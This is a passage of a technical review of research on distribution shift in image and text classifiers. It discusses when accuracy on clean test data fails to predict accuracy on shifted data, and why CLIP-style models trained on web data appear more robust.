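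### Classifiers that use different features

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, suspected that the surveys had compared models that were too similar. They used Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images in which a model has to recognise tumours and the shifted images come from a new hospital. They took ten networks of the same design, DenseNet-121, which the dataset's creators had trained with different random seeds. They then retrained only the last layer of each network, a linear classifier that turns the network's internal features into an answer. They did this with ten seeds for one to ten epochs (passes through the training data), which gave 1,000 ordinary classifiers.

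Ordinary training tends to settle on similar features each time. To get classifiers that use different ones, Teney and colleagues trained 24 copies of the last layer side by side and added a penalty for similarity:

total loss = classification loss + λ × (sum of ∇gᵢ·∇gⱼ over all training images and all pairs of copies i and j).

The gradient ∇gᵢ gives how strongly each feature affects the leading score of copy i. The product ∇gᵢ·∇gⱼ is large when two copies respond to the same features in the same way, so the penalty favors copies that respond differently. This method produced another 24,000 classifiers. Classifiers for the same one of the ten networks had the same features available and differed only in how they weighted them.

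Among these diverse classifiers, shifted accuracy first rose with clean accuracy and then fell, so the classifier that did best on the new hospital's images was not the one that did best on clean data. Among the ordinary classifiers, shifted accuracy only fell as clean accuracy rose. In nearly all of the ten networks, these classifiers became more accurate on clean images and less accurate on shifted ones with more epochs of training.

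Among ordinary classifiers, shifted accuracy falls only slightly as clean accuracy rises. In the supplement to *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, the enlarged plots span only about two percentage points on each axis, with clean accuracy between roughly 96% and 98% for most networks. The large trade-offs occur among classifiers trained with the diversity penalty, which few engineers would use. Teney and colleagues also note that methods with built-in knowledge of the task beat all of their classifiers on both clean and shifted images, so the trade-off does not limit what is possible on this dataset.

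They also prove that this trade-off can occur in linear regression. Adding a spurious feature always lowers the error on clean data, but it raises the error on shifted data if the feature's noise changes enough. In an invented example, the quantity to predict has a variance of 1, and a cue equals that quantity plus noise with a variance of 0.25. The best weight for the cue is 0.8, which cuts the mean squared error from 1 to 0.2. If the noise variance rises to 4 under the shift, the same weight gives an error of 0.04 + 0.64 × 4 = 2.6, which is worse than ignoring the cue, even though the cue is still positively correlated with the quantity.

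### How a survey can miss a falling relation

Teney and colleagues replotted their ordinary classifiers the way a survey might, with only those trained for ten epochs and all ten networks in one plot. The downward trends disappeared, and the points formed the vertical line that Wenzel and colleagues had reported.

Fixing the number of epochs removes most of the variation that produced the fall. Pooling the networks can hide what is left. In an invented example, further training moves one network's classifier from 96% clean and 82% shifted accuracy to 97% and 81%, and another's from 97% and 89% to 98% and 88%. Shifted accuracy falls by one percentage point in each network, but the correlation between clean and shifted accuracy across the four classifiers is +0.6, because the second network is better on both kinds of data.

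Choosing models by clean accuracy has a similar effect. Spawrious, which introduces a benchmark for spurious features, tuned every method for clean accuracy, so that all of them reached 98–99%, and reported no correlation between clean and shifted accuracy. Teney and colleagues object that this procedure leaves only models within a narrow range of clean accuracy. It also excludes the models whose better shifted accuracy came with some loss of clean accuracy.

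They tested five more datasets without the diversity penalty. They used standard training and common ways of rebalancing or mixing the training data, and recorded clean and shifted accuracy after every epoch.

| Dataset | Task | Shifted score | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildTime-arXiv | Sort research abstracts into 172 fields | Accuracy in another period | Clear trade-off |
| Waterbirds | Tell two classes of birds apart | Accuracy in the worst group | Clear trade-off |
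| CivilComments | Recognise toxic comments | Accuracy in the worst group | Trade-off after full fine-tuning, minimal if only the last layer is trained |
| WildTime-Yearbook | Sort portraits into male and female | Accuracy in another period | Mostly rising, with a small trade-off at the top |
| WildTime-MIMIC-Readmission | Predict whether a patient returns to hospital | Performance in another period | Mostly rising |

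Four of the five datasets show a reversal to some extent, but they provide limited evidence about natural shifts in images. Only Waterbirds and Yearbook contain images, and Waterbirds is synthetic. Its creators deliberately reversed the link between bird and background in the test data. Worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy in any combination of label and background (or label and topic), is also more sensitive to a spurious cue than average accuracy.

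Yearbook is the only natural image shift left in the table. Its trade-off is small, but it appears where clean accuracy is between about 97% and 100%, the range in which leading models are compared. A benchmark with scores this high would be saturated, and a model with a slightly higher clean score could also be slightly less accurate on shifted data.

### Label errors that a network memorises

*Accuracy on the wrong line* describes a way to deliberately reverse the relation between clean and shifted accuracy. The researchers first used coloured MNIST, where a network has to decide whether a handwritten digit is below five. In the training data, a digit's colour partly predicted its label. The researchers mislabelled some of the training images and trained a small three-layer network until it made no errors on its training data, wrong labels included. The shifted test data had correct labels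 and a weaker link between colour and label. Clean and shifted accuracy rose together when few training labels were wrong, but when many were wrong, shifted accuracy fell as clean accuracy rose.

The second experiment used a version of a satellite image dataset in which the 30 image categories are correlated with regions of the world. The researchers fine-tuned more than 400 networks from five ImageNet-trained designs, varying the learning rate, the penalty on large weights and the layer width. They used the dataset's ordinary test set as shifted data.

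| Training labels | Errors left on the training data | Clean and shifted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | None | Rise together |
| Noise with probability 0.5 | None | Move in opposite directions |
| Noise with probability 0.5 | Some | Rise together, but less closely |

The spurious link between region and category was present in all three groups, so it can't by itself reverse the relation between clean and shifted accuracy. Comparing the first two rows isolates the effect of the wrong labels. The networks in the third row had not memorised all the wrong labels, because the researchers stopped training early, used a stronger penalty or made the layers narrower. Early stopping is therefore one way to restore the positive relation. The researchers also report evidence that the spurious link is necessary for the reversal on these datasets.

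Their explanation divides the features into signal features, which determine the correct label, and nuisance features, which are irrelevant to it. It works in four steps:

1. A wrong label contradicts the signal features, so the classifier can fit it only by putting weight on nuisance features.
2. A larger training set with the same error rate contains more wrong labels, so the classifier uses more nuisance features.
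3. On clean test data, the nuisance features vary as they did in training and their effects largely cancel. Clean accuracy can therefore still improve with more data.
4. A shift that moves many nuisance features against their weights makes these effects add up, and they push correctly classified items across the decision boundary.

A spurious feature can make this worse if it is easier to learn than the genuine features. The network may then learn it and treat the genuine features as nuisance, which leaves more features available for memorising errors.

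The formal result concerns a linear classifier that uses k nuisance features, and it has three conditions. First, the weight of each nuisance feature has a size between τ and M. Second, the average shift νᵢ of the nuisance features opposes their weights wᵢ strongly enough that

−(sum of wᵢνᵢ) ≥ γ × (sum of |wᵢ|), with γ > 0.

Third, items that the classifier labels positive have scores of at most τγk, so none is too far from the boundary. If C is the highest such score and σ measures the random spread of the shift in each feature, the shift turns a positive answer into a negative one with a probability of at least

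1 − exp(−k × (τγ − C/k)² ÷ (2σ²M²)).

Suppose every nuisance weight is 0.1, an item has a score of 2, and the shift moves each feature against its weight by a normally distributed amount with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1. With 25 nuisance features, the shift lowers the score by an average of 1.25, and the answer changes in about 7% of cases. With 100 features, it lowers the score by an average of 5, and the answer changes in 99.9% of cases. The formula's lower bound for this second case is 98.9%. A later result relaxes the third condition, so that only some items need low scores.

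In a simulation with one signal feature and 299 nuisance features, more training data raised clean accuracy at every rate of label noise but lowered shifted accuracy when some labels were wrong. So collecting more data of the same quality can strengthen the negative relationship between clean and shifted accuracy.

The second condition, that the shift must oppose the classifier's weights, matters most for real shifts. Miller and colleagues derived their rising line by assuming instead that the shift's direction is unrelated to the classifier. If the 100 shifts in the example had random signs, they would typically change the score by about 0.5 in total instead of 5. The researchers argue that even slight opposition is enough, but that is true only if the opposition doesn't shrink as the number of features grows. In the simulation, the relation was negative when the average shift was within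 45° of directly opposing the weights, and it became positive as the angle approached 90°.

The label noise is also extreme. A noise probability of 0.5 is far above the 12% of wrong labels that Volkov and colleagues found in ImageNet's test set. ImageNet's errors are also largely systematic, while the added ones are random. On ordinary FMoW satellite images, without added noise or an added link between region and category, Miller and colleagues found that shifted accuracy rose with clean accuracy along a precise line. The experiments with added noise show that memorised errors can reverse this relation, but not that they do so in current benchmarks.

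### Mixtures of two groups

Many shifts change the proportions of groups that were already in the training data. Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy on the Curve*, trained 500 models on each of six datasets in which a majority group typically made up 90% of the training data and a minority group 10%. On each dataset they kept the training data fixed and varied the network design, the training time and settings such as the learning rate. The shifted test set contained equal numbers from both groups. If M is a model's accuracy on the majority and m its accuracy on the minority, then

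clean accuracy = 0.9M + 0.1m,
shifted accuracy = 0.5M + 0.5m.

In three datasets, a spurious feature separated the groups. For example, most cats were indoors and most dogs outdoors, so the minority was outdoor cats and indoor dogs. In the other three datasets, the minority was rare but not defined by a spurious feature.

Liang and colleagues plotted minority accuracy against majority accuracy and found that the models lay close to a single curve, similar to a parabola that bends upwards, which they call a "moon shape". The curve bent much more in the datasets with a spurious feature, where minority accuracy fell over part of the curve as majority accuracy rose. On probit axes, the curve became straight for the datasets without a spurious feature but stayed curved for the others.

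Three invented models show how such a curve affects average scores:

| Model | Majority | Minority | Clean test, 90:10 | Shifted test, 80:20 | Shifted test, 50:50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 60% | 69.0% | 68.0% | 65.0% |
| B | 85% | 40% | 80.5% | 76.0% | 62.5% |
| C | 95% | 75% | 93.0% | 91.0% | 85.0% |

Model B has learned to use the background, which helps on the majority and hurts on the minority. Its average on the 80:20 test is 8 points higher than A's, but its minority accuracy is 20 points lower. B's average on the 50:50 test is also lower than A's, so someone who saw only the clean and 80:20 scores would wrongly conclude that B is better everywhere. Model C has also learned to recognise the animals themselves, so it is the best on every test.

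If a model gains one point on the majority and loses x points on the minority, its clean accuracy rises when x is below 9, and its accuracy on the 50:50 test falls when x is above 1. Clean and shifted accuracy therefore move in opposite directions when x is between 1 and 9.

Liang and colleagues tested whether the spurious feature causes the bend by changing only its strength. They trained models on CIFAR-10 pictures of birds, cars, horses and planes to separate things that fly from things on land. The spurious feature was whether a picture showed a vehicle or an animal. Every training set had 10,000 pictures, 5,000 for each label, with 6,000 vehicles and 4,000 animals. The sets differed only in how often vehicles and animals appeared with each label. The curve bent more when this link was stronger.

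The curve also appeared among models trained for the same number of epochs, among models trained from scratch, and with training methods designed for distribution shifts. It appeared with three groups of equal size too, so it doesn't require one group to be rare. Unlike in the tissue images of Teney and colleagues, minority accuracy falls as majority accuracy rises only among the less accurate models, and the models that do best on the majority also do well on the minority. A spurious feature can therefore make clean accuracy a misleading way to compare mediocre models, even if the model with the highest clean accuracy is also the best on shifted data.

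Methods that estimate shifted accuracy without labels are also less reliable when there are spurious features. Liang and colleagues found that one such method, which uses how often pairs of models agree, overestimates accuracy when a spurious feature is present, because models that rely on the same feature make the same mistakes. *ODP-Bench* (2025) reports that current prediction methods fail on shifts between groups with a strong spurious correlation. On single categories of PACS, which have no such correlation, the average rank correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.64 to 0.79.

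The trade-off between groups exists in newer models too. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two vision-language models, Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on training sets with increasing shares of images that contained misleading cues. As the share grew, both models became more accurate on images with kinds of misleading cues they had not seen in training, and less accurate on images without misleading cues.

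### Searching a shifted test set for reversals

Liang and colleagues knew which images belonged to the minority. Most shifted test sets lack this information, so average accuracy could hide a group like the minority in the table. Teney and colleagues mention an early example, CIFAR-10-Neg, a subset of CIFAR images on which classifiers with higher clean accuracy do worse.

Salaudeen and colleagues search for such groups with a method called OODSelect. They train between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and record which shifted items each model gets right. Every item receives a weight between 0 and 1, and a model's subset accuracy is its weighted average over the items. An optimiser then adjusts the weights to minimise

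correlation(clean accuracy, subset accuracy) + λ × (S − sum of weights)².

The first term makes the correlation as negative as possible, and the second keeps the subset close to a chosen size S. The researchers repeat the search for many values of S and report the largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower. They compute the correlations on probit-transformed accuracies.

| Shifted test set | Items | Largest subset | Share | Correlation, all items | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
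|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% | 0.85 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments (text) | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% | 0.98 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% | 0.80 | −0.62 | +0.28 |
| VLCS (photographs from another collection) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% | 0.95 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% | 0.99 | −0.54 | −0.28 |
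| Terra Incognita (wildlife) | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% | 0.89 | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS (sketches) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% | 0.81 | −0.30 | +0.35 |

The last column matters to anyone who picks models from a ranked list. Salaudeen and colleagues say that using rank correlations does not change their conclusions, but in two of the seven rows the rank correlation is positive. In these subsets, a minority of models with unusual scores probably produces the negative correlation, while the order of the models by shifted accuracy still roughly follows their order by clean accuracy. For hospital 5, a smaller subset of 15,000 images has a clearly negative rank correlation of −0.71. For PACS, the rank correlation is positive at every size from 50 images upwards.

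The wildlife subset is the easiest to interpret. It contains animals that are partly hidden or photographed in infrared. The images left out, such as a daylight picture with a bobcat in the centre, look more like the training data. In the X-ray subset, 68% of the images are labelled "Pleural Other", compared with 61% of the full set. The subset also differs from the full set in its proportions of sexes, ethnic groups and patients with medical devices. Salaudeen and colleagues also had AI models describe what the selected images have in common, but found the descriptions inconsistent.

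A subset can show a reversal even if the better model does better on most of its images. Suppose the better model loses 10 points on a group of 20 images and gains 3 points on another group of 60. Its accuracy on all 80 images changes by (60 × 3 − 20 × 10) ÷ 80 = −0.25 points, so they form a subset with a reversal. A search for the largest subset will add images on which better models do better until the correlation reaches the threshold. The 77% for X-rays is therefore an upper limit on the share of images in a reversed subset, and the group on which better models do worse may be much smaller.

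*Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026) quotes one of the researchers, Marzyeh Ghassemi, who says the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". The correlations don't establish that, because a correlation of −0.46 is a loose tendency across models, and the best model on clean data need not be the worst on the subset.

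### Does the selection create the reversal?

An obvious objection is that images chosen to produce a negative correlation are bound to show one. With thousands of images to choose from, an optimiser could pick a set where the correlation depends on which images each model got right by chance.

Salaudeen and colleagues guard against this by splitting the models into three groups. They use 60% of the models to select images, another 20% to choose the best version of the search, and the remaining 20% to compute the correlations in the table. The images stay the same throughout. If the negative correlations were an accident of the first group of models, they shouldn't recur in the last group, but they did.

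A random split can put closely related models, such as ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, on both sides. The researchers therefore repeated the test with each design family kept on one side, so ResNets, for example, were used only for selection or only for testing. The correlations became weaker, but the conclusions held. They give the X-ray data, which has the strongest reversals, as an example.

They also reply that a large subset with a negative correlation is not guaranteed to exist. Random subsets of more than a few hundred images generally had about the same positive correlation as the full test set. Choosing the images that look least like the training data, as measured by CLIP, didn't produce a negative correlation either.

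The single-skill model of Recht and colleagues supports this reply, because it implies that no choice of images could produce a reversal that recurs in new vision models. The held-out results therefore suggest that vision models differ in more than overall skill on these datasets.

However, all these checks use new models, not new images. OODSelect gives no rule for deciding whether a new X-ray belongs to the subset, so a hospital couldn't use it to predict which patients' X-rays a model will misclassify. Testing whether the pattern holds for new images would also require such a rule.

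Wrong labels are another possible cause. A better model is more likely to give the true answer for a mislabelled image and be marked wrong, so a group of such images would show a reversal without any spurious feature. Salaudeen and colleagues report a correlation near zero among the images most often misclassified, which suggests that their method doesn't simply find difficult or mislabelled images. Their figures only partly support this. The correlation is −0.44 among the 7,500 most-missed X-rays, and the rank correlation is −0.74 among the 2,500 most-missed images from hospital 5. Wrong labels are unlikely to explain all the reversals, but experts could estimate how many they do explain by relabelling a sample of the selected images.

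Vision-language models that had not been trained specifically on these datasets showed positive correlations of 0.62 to 1.00 on the selected subsets, which suggests that the reversals depend on what the models learned from a particular training set. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against treating this as evidence of robustness, because the clean and shifted images may be equally unfamiliar to such models, or both may have been in the training data.

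### How common reversals are on natural data

Reversals appear to be rare over whole test sets with natural shifts. Wenzel and colleagues saw none in 172 pairs, and all seven full test sets in the OODSelect study had correlations of at least 0.80. Teney and colleagues found reversals on natural images only in Camelyon17 and at the top end of Yearbook, and both effects are small under ordinary training.

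On Camelyon17, Salaudeen and colleagues found that clean and shifted accuracy had correlations of 0.99 and 0.80 for the two shifted hospitals across 944 models. Teney and colleagues found that higher clean accuracy went with lower shifted accuracy on the same dataset among classifiers built on the same network. These results are compatible because the studies compared different models. Clean accuracy can be a good guide for choosing between designs but a poor one for deciding when to stop training a particular network.

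We can't tell from these counts how often reversals occur, because the counts depend on which models researchers train and keep. Teney and colleagues say the frequency is difficult to estimate. In their replies to reviewers, they explain that they aimed to prove that reversals exist, which is enough to show that nobody should assume a positive relation without checking. They also cite a later study by Naganuma and colleagues, which tried a wider range of training settings than earlier work and found more varied relations than a single line.

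Reversals seem more common within subsets. Six of the seven test sets in the OODSelect study contain a subset of at least 800 items on which both kinds of correlation are negative. However, one of the six consists of text, and all seven come from collections designed for studying distribution shift, so the proportion may not apply to ImageNet-V2 or similar test sets. In the study's preprint, Salaudeen and colleagues write that the positive correlation "is often" an artefact of averaging over different kinds of items, but in the conference proceedings they write that it "can be".

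Researchers also disagree about what the subsets mean. Salaudeen and colleagues associate Wenzel and colleagues with the view that a cue isn't spurious if it still helps on average under the shift. Salaudeen and colleagues reply that such a cue still harms the people in the affected subset, and that a test set with the same biases as the training data will hide this harm. The positive relation over the whole test set is what matters to a buyer who needs only the highest average accuracy, but a hospital that has to diagnose every group of patients reliably also needs separate results for each group.

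## Training data and models trained on web-scale collections

Most of the models in the surveys were trained on ImageNet or another single labelled dataset. OpenAI trained CLIP, released in 2021, on 400 million web images with their captions, and it scored far above the trend for ImageNet-trained models on several shifted test sets. Researchers have since disagreed about whether CLIP handles unfamiliar images better or its training data already included images like those in the tests.

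### CLIP's departure from the trend

CLIP uses one network to turn an image into a list of numbers and another to do the same for text. Training makes the two lists similar for an image and its own caption, and dissimilar for mismatched pairs. To classify a photograph, CLIP turns a sentence for each category, such as "A photo of a goldfish", into a list and picks the category whose list is most similar to the photograph's. This is called zero-shot classification because CLIP needs no labelled examples from the dataset.

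Radford and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, tested CLIP on the seven natural shifts that Taori and colleagues had used. The best version scored 76.2% on ImageNet, about the same as a ResNet-101. But for the zero-shot CLIP models, the gap between ImageNet accuracy and shifted accuracy was up to 75% smaller than usual.

Some of this gain came from being able to change CLIP's text labels to suit each test set. Two of the test sets use broad categories such as "person", which an ImageNet classifier can predict only by pooling its categories for baseball players, bridegrooms and scuba divers. When Radford and colleagues gave CLIP each dataset's own category names, its average effective robustness rose by 5 points, mostly because of large gains on a few datasets.

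Wang, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models*, compared CLIP with ImageNet-trained classifiers that use the same type of image network. These are their results for two of the four types:

| Test set | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ResNet-50, CLIP | ViT-B/16, ImageNet | ViT-B/16, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.1% | 59.9% | 84.2% | 66.9% |
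| ImageNet-V2 | 62.7% | 52.6% | 74.1% | 62.5% |
| ImageNet-R | 35.1% | 60.5% | 50.9% | 77.8% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 22.2% | 35.5% | 38.1% | 48.5% |
| ObjectNet | 35.8% | 39.8% | 51.1% | 53.5% |
| ImageNet-A | 0.8% | 22.8% | 50.6% | 49.4% |
| YouTube-BB (video frames) | 50.1% | 56.7% | 64.8% | 64.1% |
| ImageNet-Vid (video frames) | 60.1% | 64.9% | 81.8% | 80.3% |

ImageNet accuracy is a poor guide for choosing between these models. CLIP's ResNet-50 scores 16 points lower than the ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet but 25 points higher on renditions.

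On ImageNet-V2, CLIP's ResNet-50 is 6.4 points above the line of Recht and colleagues but still 10 points less accurate than the ordinary ResNet-50.

CLIP's ResNets beat the ordinary ResNets on every natural shift except ImageNet-V2, although ImageNet-A is an unfair test for the ordinary ResNet-50 because it is a collection of a ResNet-50's errors. Wang and colleagues make this claim about CLIP in general, but it isn't true of the vision transformers. CLIP's ViT-B/16 is slightly behind on ImageNet-A and both video sets, and it has large leads only on renditions and sketches. CLIP had no general advantage on corruptions either. Wang and colleagues found that, across synthetic shifts and deliberate attacks together, its robustness was on average 11.8% lower than the ordinary models'.

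### Separating the data from the language

CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways, so no one could tell from its results alone which difference explained its robustness. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) considered five possible causes: the number of training images, the kind of images, captions during training, text prompts during testing, and the training objective that matches images with texts. Radford and colleagues had already found that the network's design and size did not affect CLIP's robustness. The number of images was also an unlikely cause, because earlier experiments with random subsets had changed accuracy without moving models off the line.

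Fang and colleagues tested the effect of captions using one set of images that had both captions and ordinary labels. Many ImageNet photographs come from Flickr, so they traced 463,622 of the training photographs back to their Flickr pages and collected the titles, descriptions and tags. For 94% of the photographs, this text contained the name of the ImageNet category. They trained one ResNet-50 on these photographs with the captions, using CLIP's method, and another with the ordinary labels. Both kinds of model followed roughly the same line on the shifted test sets, far below CLIP. Starting the caption-trained model with the text network from OpenAI's finished CLIP model raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

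Next they tried to reproduce CLIP's robustness without a language model. They used YFCC-15M, a collection of about 15 million captioned Flickr images on which CLIP training produces effective robustness. They started with a network trained on the images alone to match distorted copies of the same picture, then fine-tuned it on the 11% of images whose captions named exactly one ImageNet category. Its effective robustness was similar to that of a CLIP model trained on all the images and captions. It reached 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for the CLIP model.

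The experiments did not support the other two candidate explanations, the prompts and the training objective. In over a hundred trials with different prompts, effective robustness rose only when accuracy fell, and mixing CLIP's answers with random guesses had the same effect. Several image-only methods with related training objectives showed little or no effective robustness when trained on ImageNet images.

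Fang and colleagues concluded that nearly all of CLIP's robustness comes from the kind of images it was trained on, and that captions help mainly by making it easy to collect varied images. Their comparison of training methods on identical images is strong evidence for this, but the models were weak. The caption-trained ResNet-50 reached only 31.5% on ImageNet, so captions could still matter at the scale of the original CLIP. The experiments also don't show which properties of web images help.

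### Copies of test images

CLIP's training data may have contained the test images. Radford and colleagues searched it for near-copies of test images from 35 datasets. They found none for nine of the datasets, and the median overlap was 2.2%. To estimate the effect, they compared accuracy on all the test images with accuracy on those that had no copy. The largest gain from overlap was 0.6 points, on a dataset of bird species. In a test of guessing the country where a photograph was taken, 21.5% of the images overlapped, but the gain was only 0.2 points. The captions of those copies often didn't mention the place, so the copies helped little. Radford and colleagues warn that their detector may have missed copies, and that the images with copies may have been easier or harder than the rest.

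OpenAI's training data are private, but LAION-400M is a public collection of similar size. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) found near-copies of 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch's drawings in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. ImageNet's test photographs had near-copies more often in ImageNet's training set (2.67%) than in LAION-400M (0.14%).

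Training images that were similar to the sketches seemed to help, as did copies. A CLIP model trained on LAION correctly classified 69% of the sketches that had a copy in the training data, but only 35% of those whose closest training image was quite different. This doesn't prove that similar training images caused the higher accuracy, because common subjects may be both easier to recognise and more frequent on the web.

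Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore removed the LAION images most similar to the test images and retrained CLIP. For each test image, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set and deleted every LAION image that was more similar than that, so the test images were no closer to the remaining LAION data than to ImageNet. Accuracy fell on some test sets but remained high overall.

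Wang and colleagues had suggested that overlap explains at least part of CLIP's results on natural shifts. The retraining experiment doesn't rule out a small effect, but it shows that copies and close matches are unlikely to be the main cause. However, deleting the images closest to particular test drawings leaves many other drawings in the training data.

### Training without drawings

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, removed the whole style instead. They labelled 19,000 random images from a deduplicated version of LAION as natural, rendition or ambiguous. Images with fine surface texture, such as photographs, counted as natural, and those with flat or simplified texture, such as sketches and paintings, counted as renditions. They trained classifiers on 13,000 of the labelled images to sort the other 200 million, and set the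 thresholds so that 98% of the validation images assigned to a style belonged to it. These thresholds excluded most of LAION, leaving 57 million images in LAION-Natural and 16 million in LAION-Rendition.

The classifiers also showed that at least 6.4% of the images left after the earlier pruning, or more than 11 million, were renditions.

The researchers then trained the same CLIP network from scratch on several collections of 57 million images. They removed images of the wrong style from the test sets and averaged accuracy over five sets of natural images and seven sets of renditions:

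| Training images | Natural test images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million natural, 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 41 million natural, 16 million renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Training without renditions gave less than half the other models' accuracy on renditions, but slightly higher accuracy on natural images. On most of the rendition sets, the model trained on natural images had about 40% of the accuracy of a model trained on an equally large random sample. This ratio was stable from 4 million to 57 million training images, so it probably holds for larger collections too. About 2% of LAION-Natural, or around a million images, may be misclassified, so the 17.8% may be too high.

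The network still learned something about drawings from natural images. Models trained on more natural images needed fewer training renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions.

Models trained only on LAION-Natural, which leaves out drawings, had the same effective robustness on the photographs in ImageNet-V2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A as models trained on unfiltered LAION. Drawings in the training data therefore don't explain CLIP's results on photographs. Some property of the web photographs must have put these models above the ImageNet trend.

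Whether a test set is shifted depends on the model's training data. ImageNet-R is shifted for a network trained on ImageNet, but much less so for one trained on millions of drawings. Strictly speaking, CLIP's zero-shot score on ImageNet isn't clean accuracy, because the test photographs come from a different source than the model's training data.

MNIST's handwritten digits really were unfamiliar to CLIP. Radford and colleagues found almost no similar images in its training set, and CLIP classified only 88% of the digits correctly. Logistic regression on the raw pixels, a much simpler method, did better. CLIP did well on digitally rendered text, which is common on the web.

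### Comparison with other models trained on large collections

Hesse and colleagues compared vision-language models, including CLIP and its successors, with ordinary classifiers that use the same image networks. The vision-language models had lower average ImageNet accuracy (74% compared with 81%) but a higher average retention ratio on the five domain-shift sets (1.00 compared with 0.56). Multiplying these averages gives a shifted accuracy of roughly 74% for the vision-language models and 45% for the ordinary classifiers. On corrupted images, the ratios were almost equal, at 0.60 and 0.62, and the same calculation gives the vision-language models an accuracy about 6 points lower.

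A ratio of 1.00 somewhat overstates how well these models keep their accuracy, because it divides accuracy on ImageNet-R's 200 categories by accuracy on all 1,000 ImageNet categories. This raises the ratio for both groups but doesn't explain the difference between them. A more important limitation is that web collections contain many drawings and other stylised pictures like those in the five sets, while ImageNet contains few.

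Hesse and colleagues argue that the training images are only part of the explanation. Of the 15 models with the highest accuracy on the domain-shift sets, 14 are vision-language models. The best of these, a version of SigLIP 2, reaches 87%. The other model is DINOv2, which was trained on a large collection of images without captions and reaches 79%.

DINOv2's collection has 142 million images, while the vision-language models on the list learned from 400 million or more. The closest match is MetaCLIP, with 400 million captioned images. A MetaCLIP model with the same type of image network as DINOv2 reaches 85%, and a smaller one reaches 78%. The collections also differ in content, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of captions, unlike the experiments by Fang and colleagues. However, the 2024 study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues cites later work in which detailed captions seemed to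 improve robustness. I think the training images explain most of the advantage on drawings, and that it is still unclear how much the captions add.

### Effective robustness with two reference test sets

Effective robustness compares a model with others of equal clean accuracy, which makes sense only if the clean test set is equally similar to each model's training data. Suppose network A was trained on one type of photograph and network B on another. Each scores 80% on new photographs of its own type and 60% on the other's, and both score 65% on a third type. If the clean test set contains A's type, A loses 15 points on the third type and B gains 5, so B looks more robust. The ranking reverses if the clean test set contains B's type.

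Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) found this reversal in real models in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*. They compared 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 trained on YFCC-15M, using ImageNet-V2 as the shifted test. The YFCC models were mostly above the ImageNet models when they plotted ImageNet-V2 accuracy against ImageNet accuracy, but mostly below them when they plotted it against accuracy on images held out from YFCC.

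Their solution is to predict shifted accuracy from both reference sets. If x is a model's accuracy on ImageNet and y its accuracy on images held out from the other training collection, the predicted accuracy β is given by

logit(β(x, y)) = w₁ × logit(x) + w₂ × logit(y) + b.

The models then lie near a plane instead of a line, and a model's effective robustness is its distance above or below that plane. YFCC and LAION have no category labels, so Shi and colleagues created labels by searching the captions for category names. They fitted the plane to models trained on each collection and on mixtures of the two. The table gives the fit for 107 models trained on ImageNet, on 15 million LAION images or on both, and the average effective robustness of the 14 models trained only on LAION.

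| Shifted test set | R², ImageNet as reference | R², both references | LAION models, ImageNet as reference | LAION models, both references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.992 | 0.999 | +1.4 points | 0.0 points |
| ImageNet-R | 0.216 | 0.982 | +9.5 points | −0.7 points |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.281 | 0.937 | +8.7 points | −1.1 points |
| ObjectNet | 0.849 | 0.906 | +4.2 points | +1.8 points |

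Across the four sets, the LAION models' average advantage falls from 5.96 points to zero. Adding a second predictor always raises R² a little, but that alone would not explain a rise from 0.216 to 0.982. The low values in the first column show that ImageNet accuracy is almost useless for predicting how models with different training data compare on renditions and sketches. It works much better for models trained on the same data.

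The same correction applies to CIFAR-10, where Miller and colleagues had found that ImageNet-trained networks were above the trend. In Shi and colleagues' data, the advantage of ImageNet-trained models on CIFAR-10.2 was 3.9 points when CIFAR-10 was the only reference and 0.6 points when ImageNet was added as a second reference.

An effective robustness of zero means that the accuracy of CLIP-style models on drawings is about what one would expect from their accuracy on both reference sets. They may still classify drawings better than other models do. The LAION reference images presumably include drawings too, so the correction removes an advantage that a user would value. Someone who needs to classify sketches should prefer the model that classifies them better, whatever the reason.

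The plane also fits less well for models very different from those used to fit it. For LAION-trained CLIP models that Shi and colleagues downloaded rather than trained themselves, effective robustness on ImageNet-R was still 7.5 points, down from 39.8. The method requires knowing each model's training data, so it can't be used on models whose data is private.

### What fine-tuning does to the advantage

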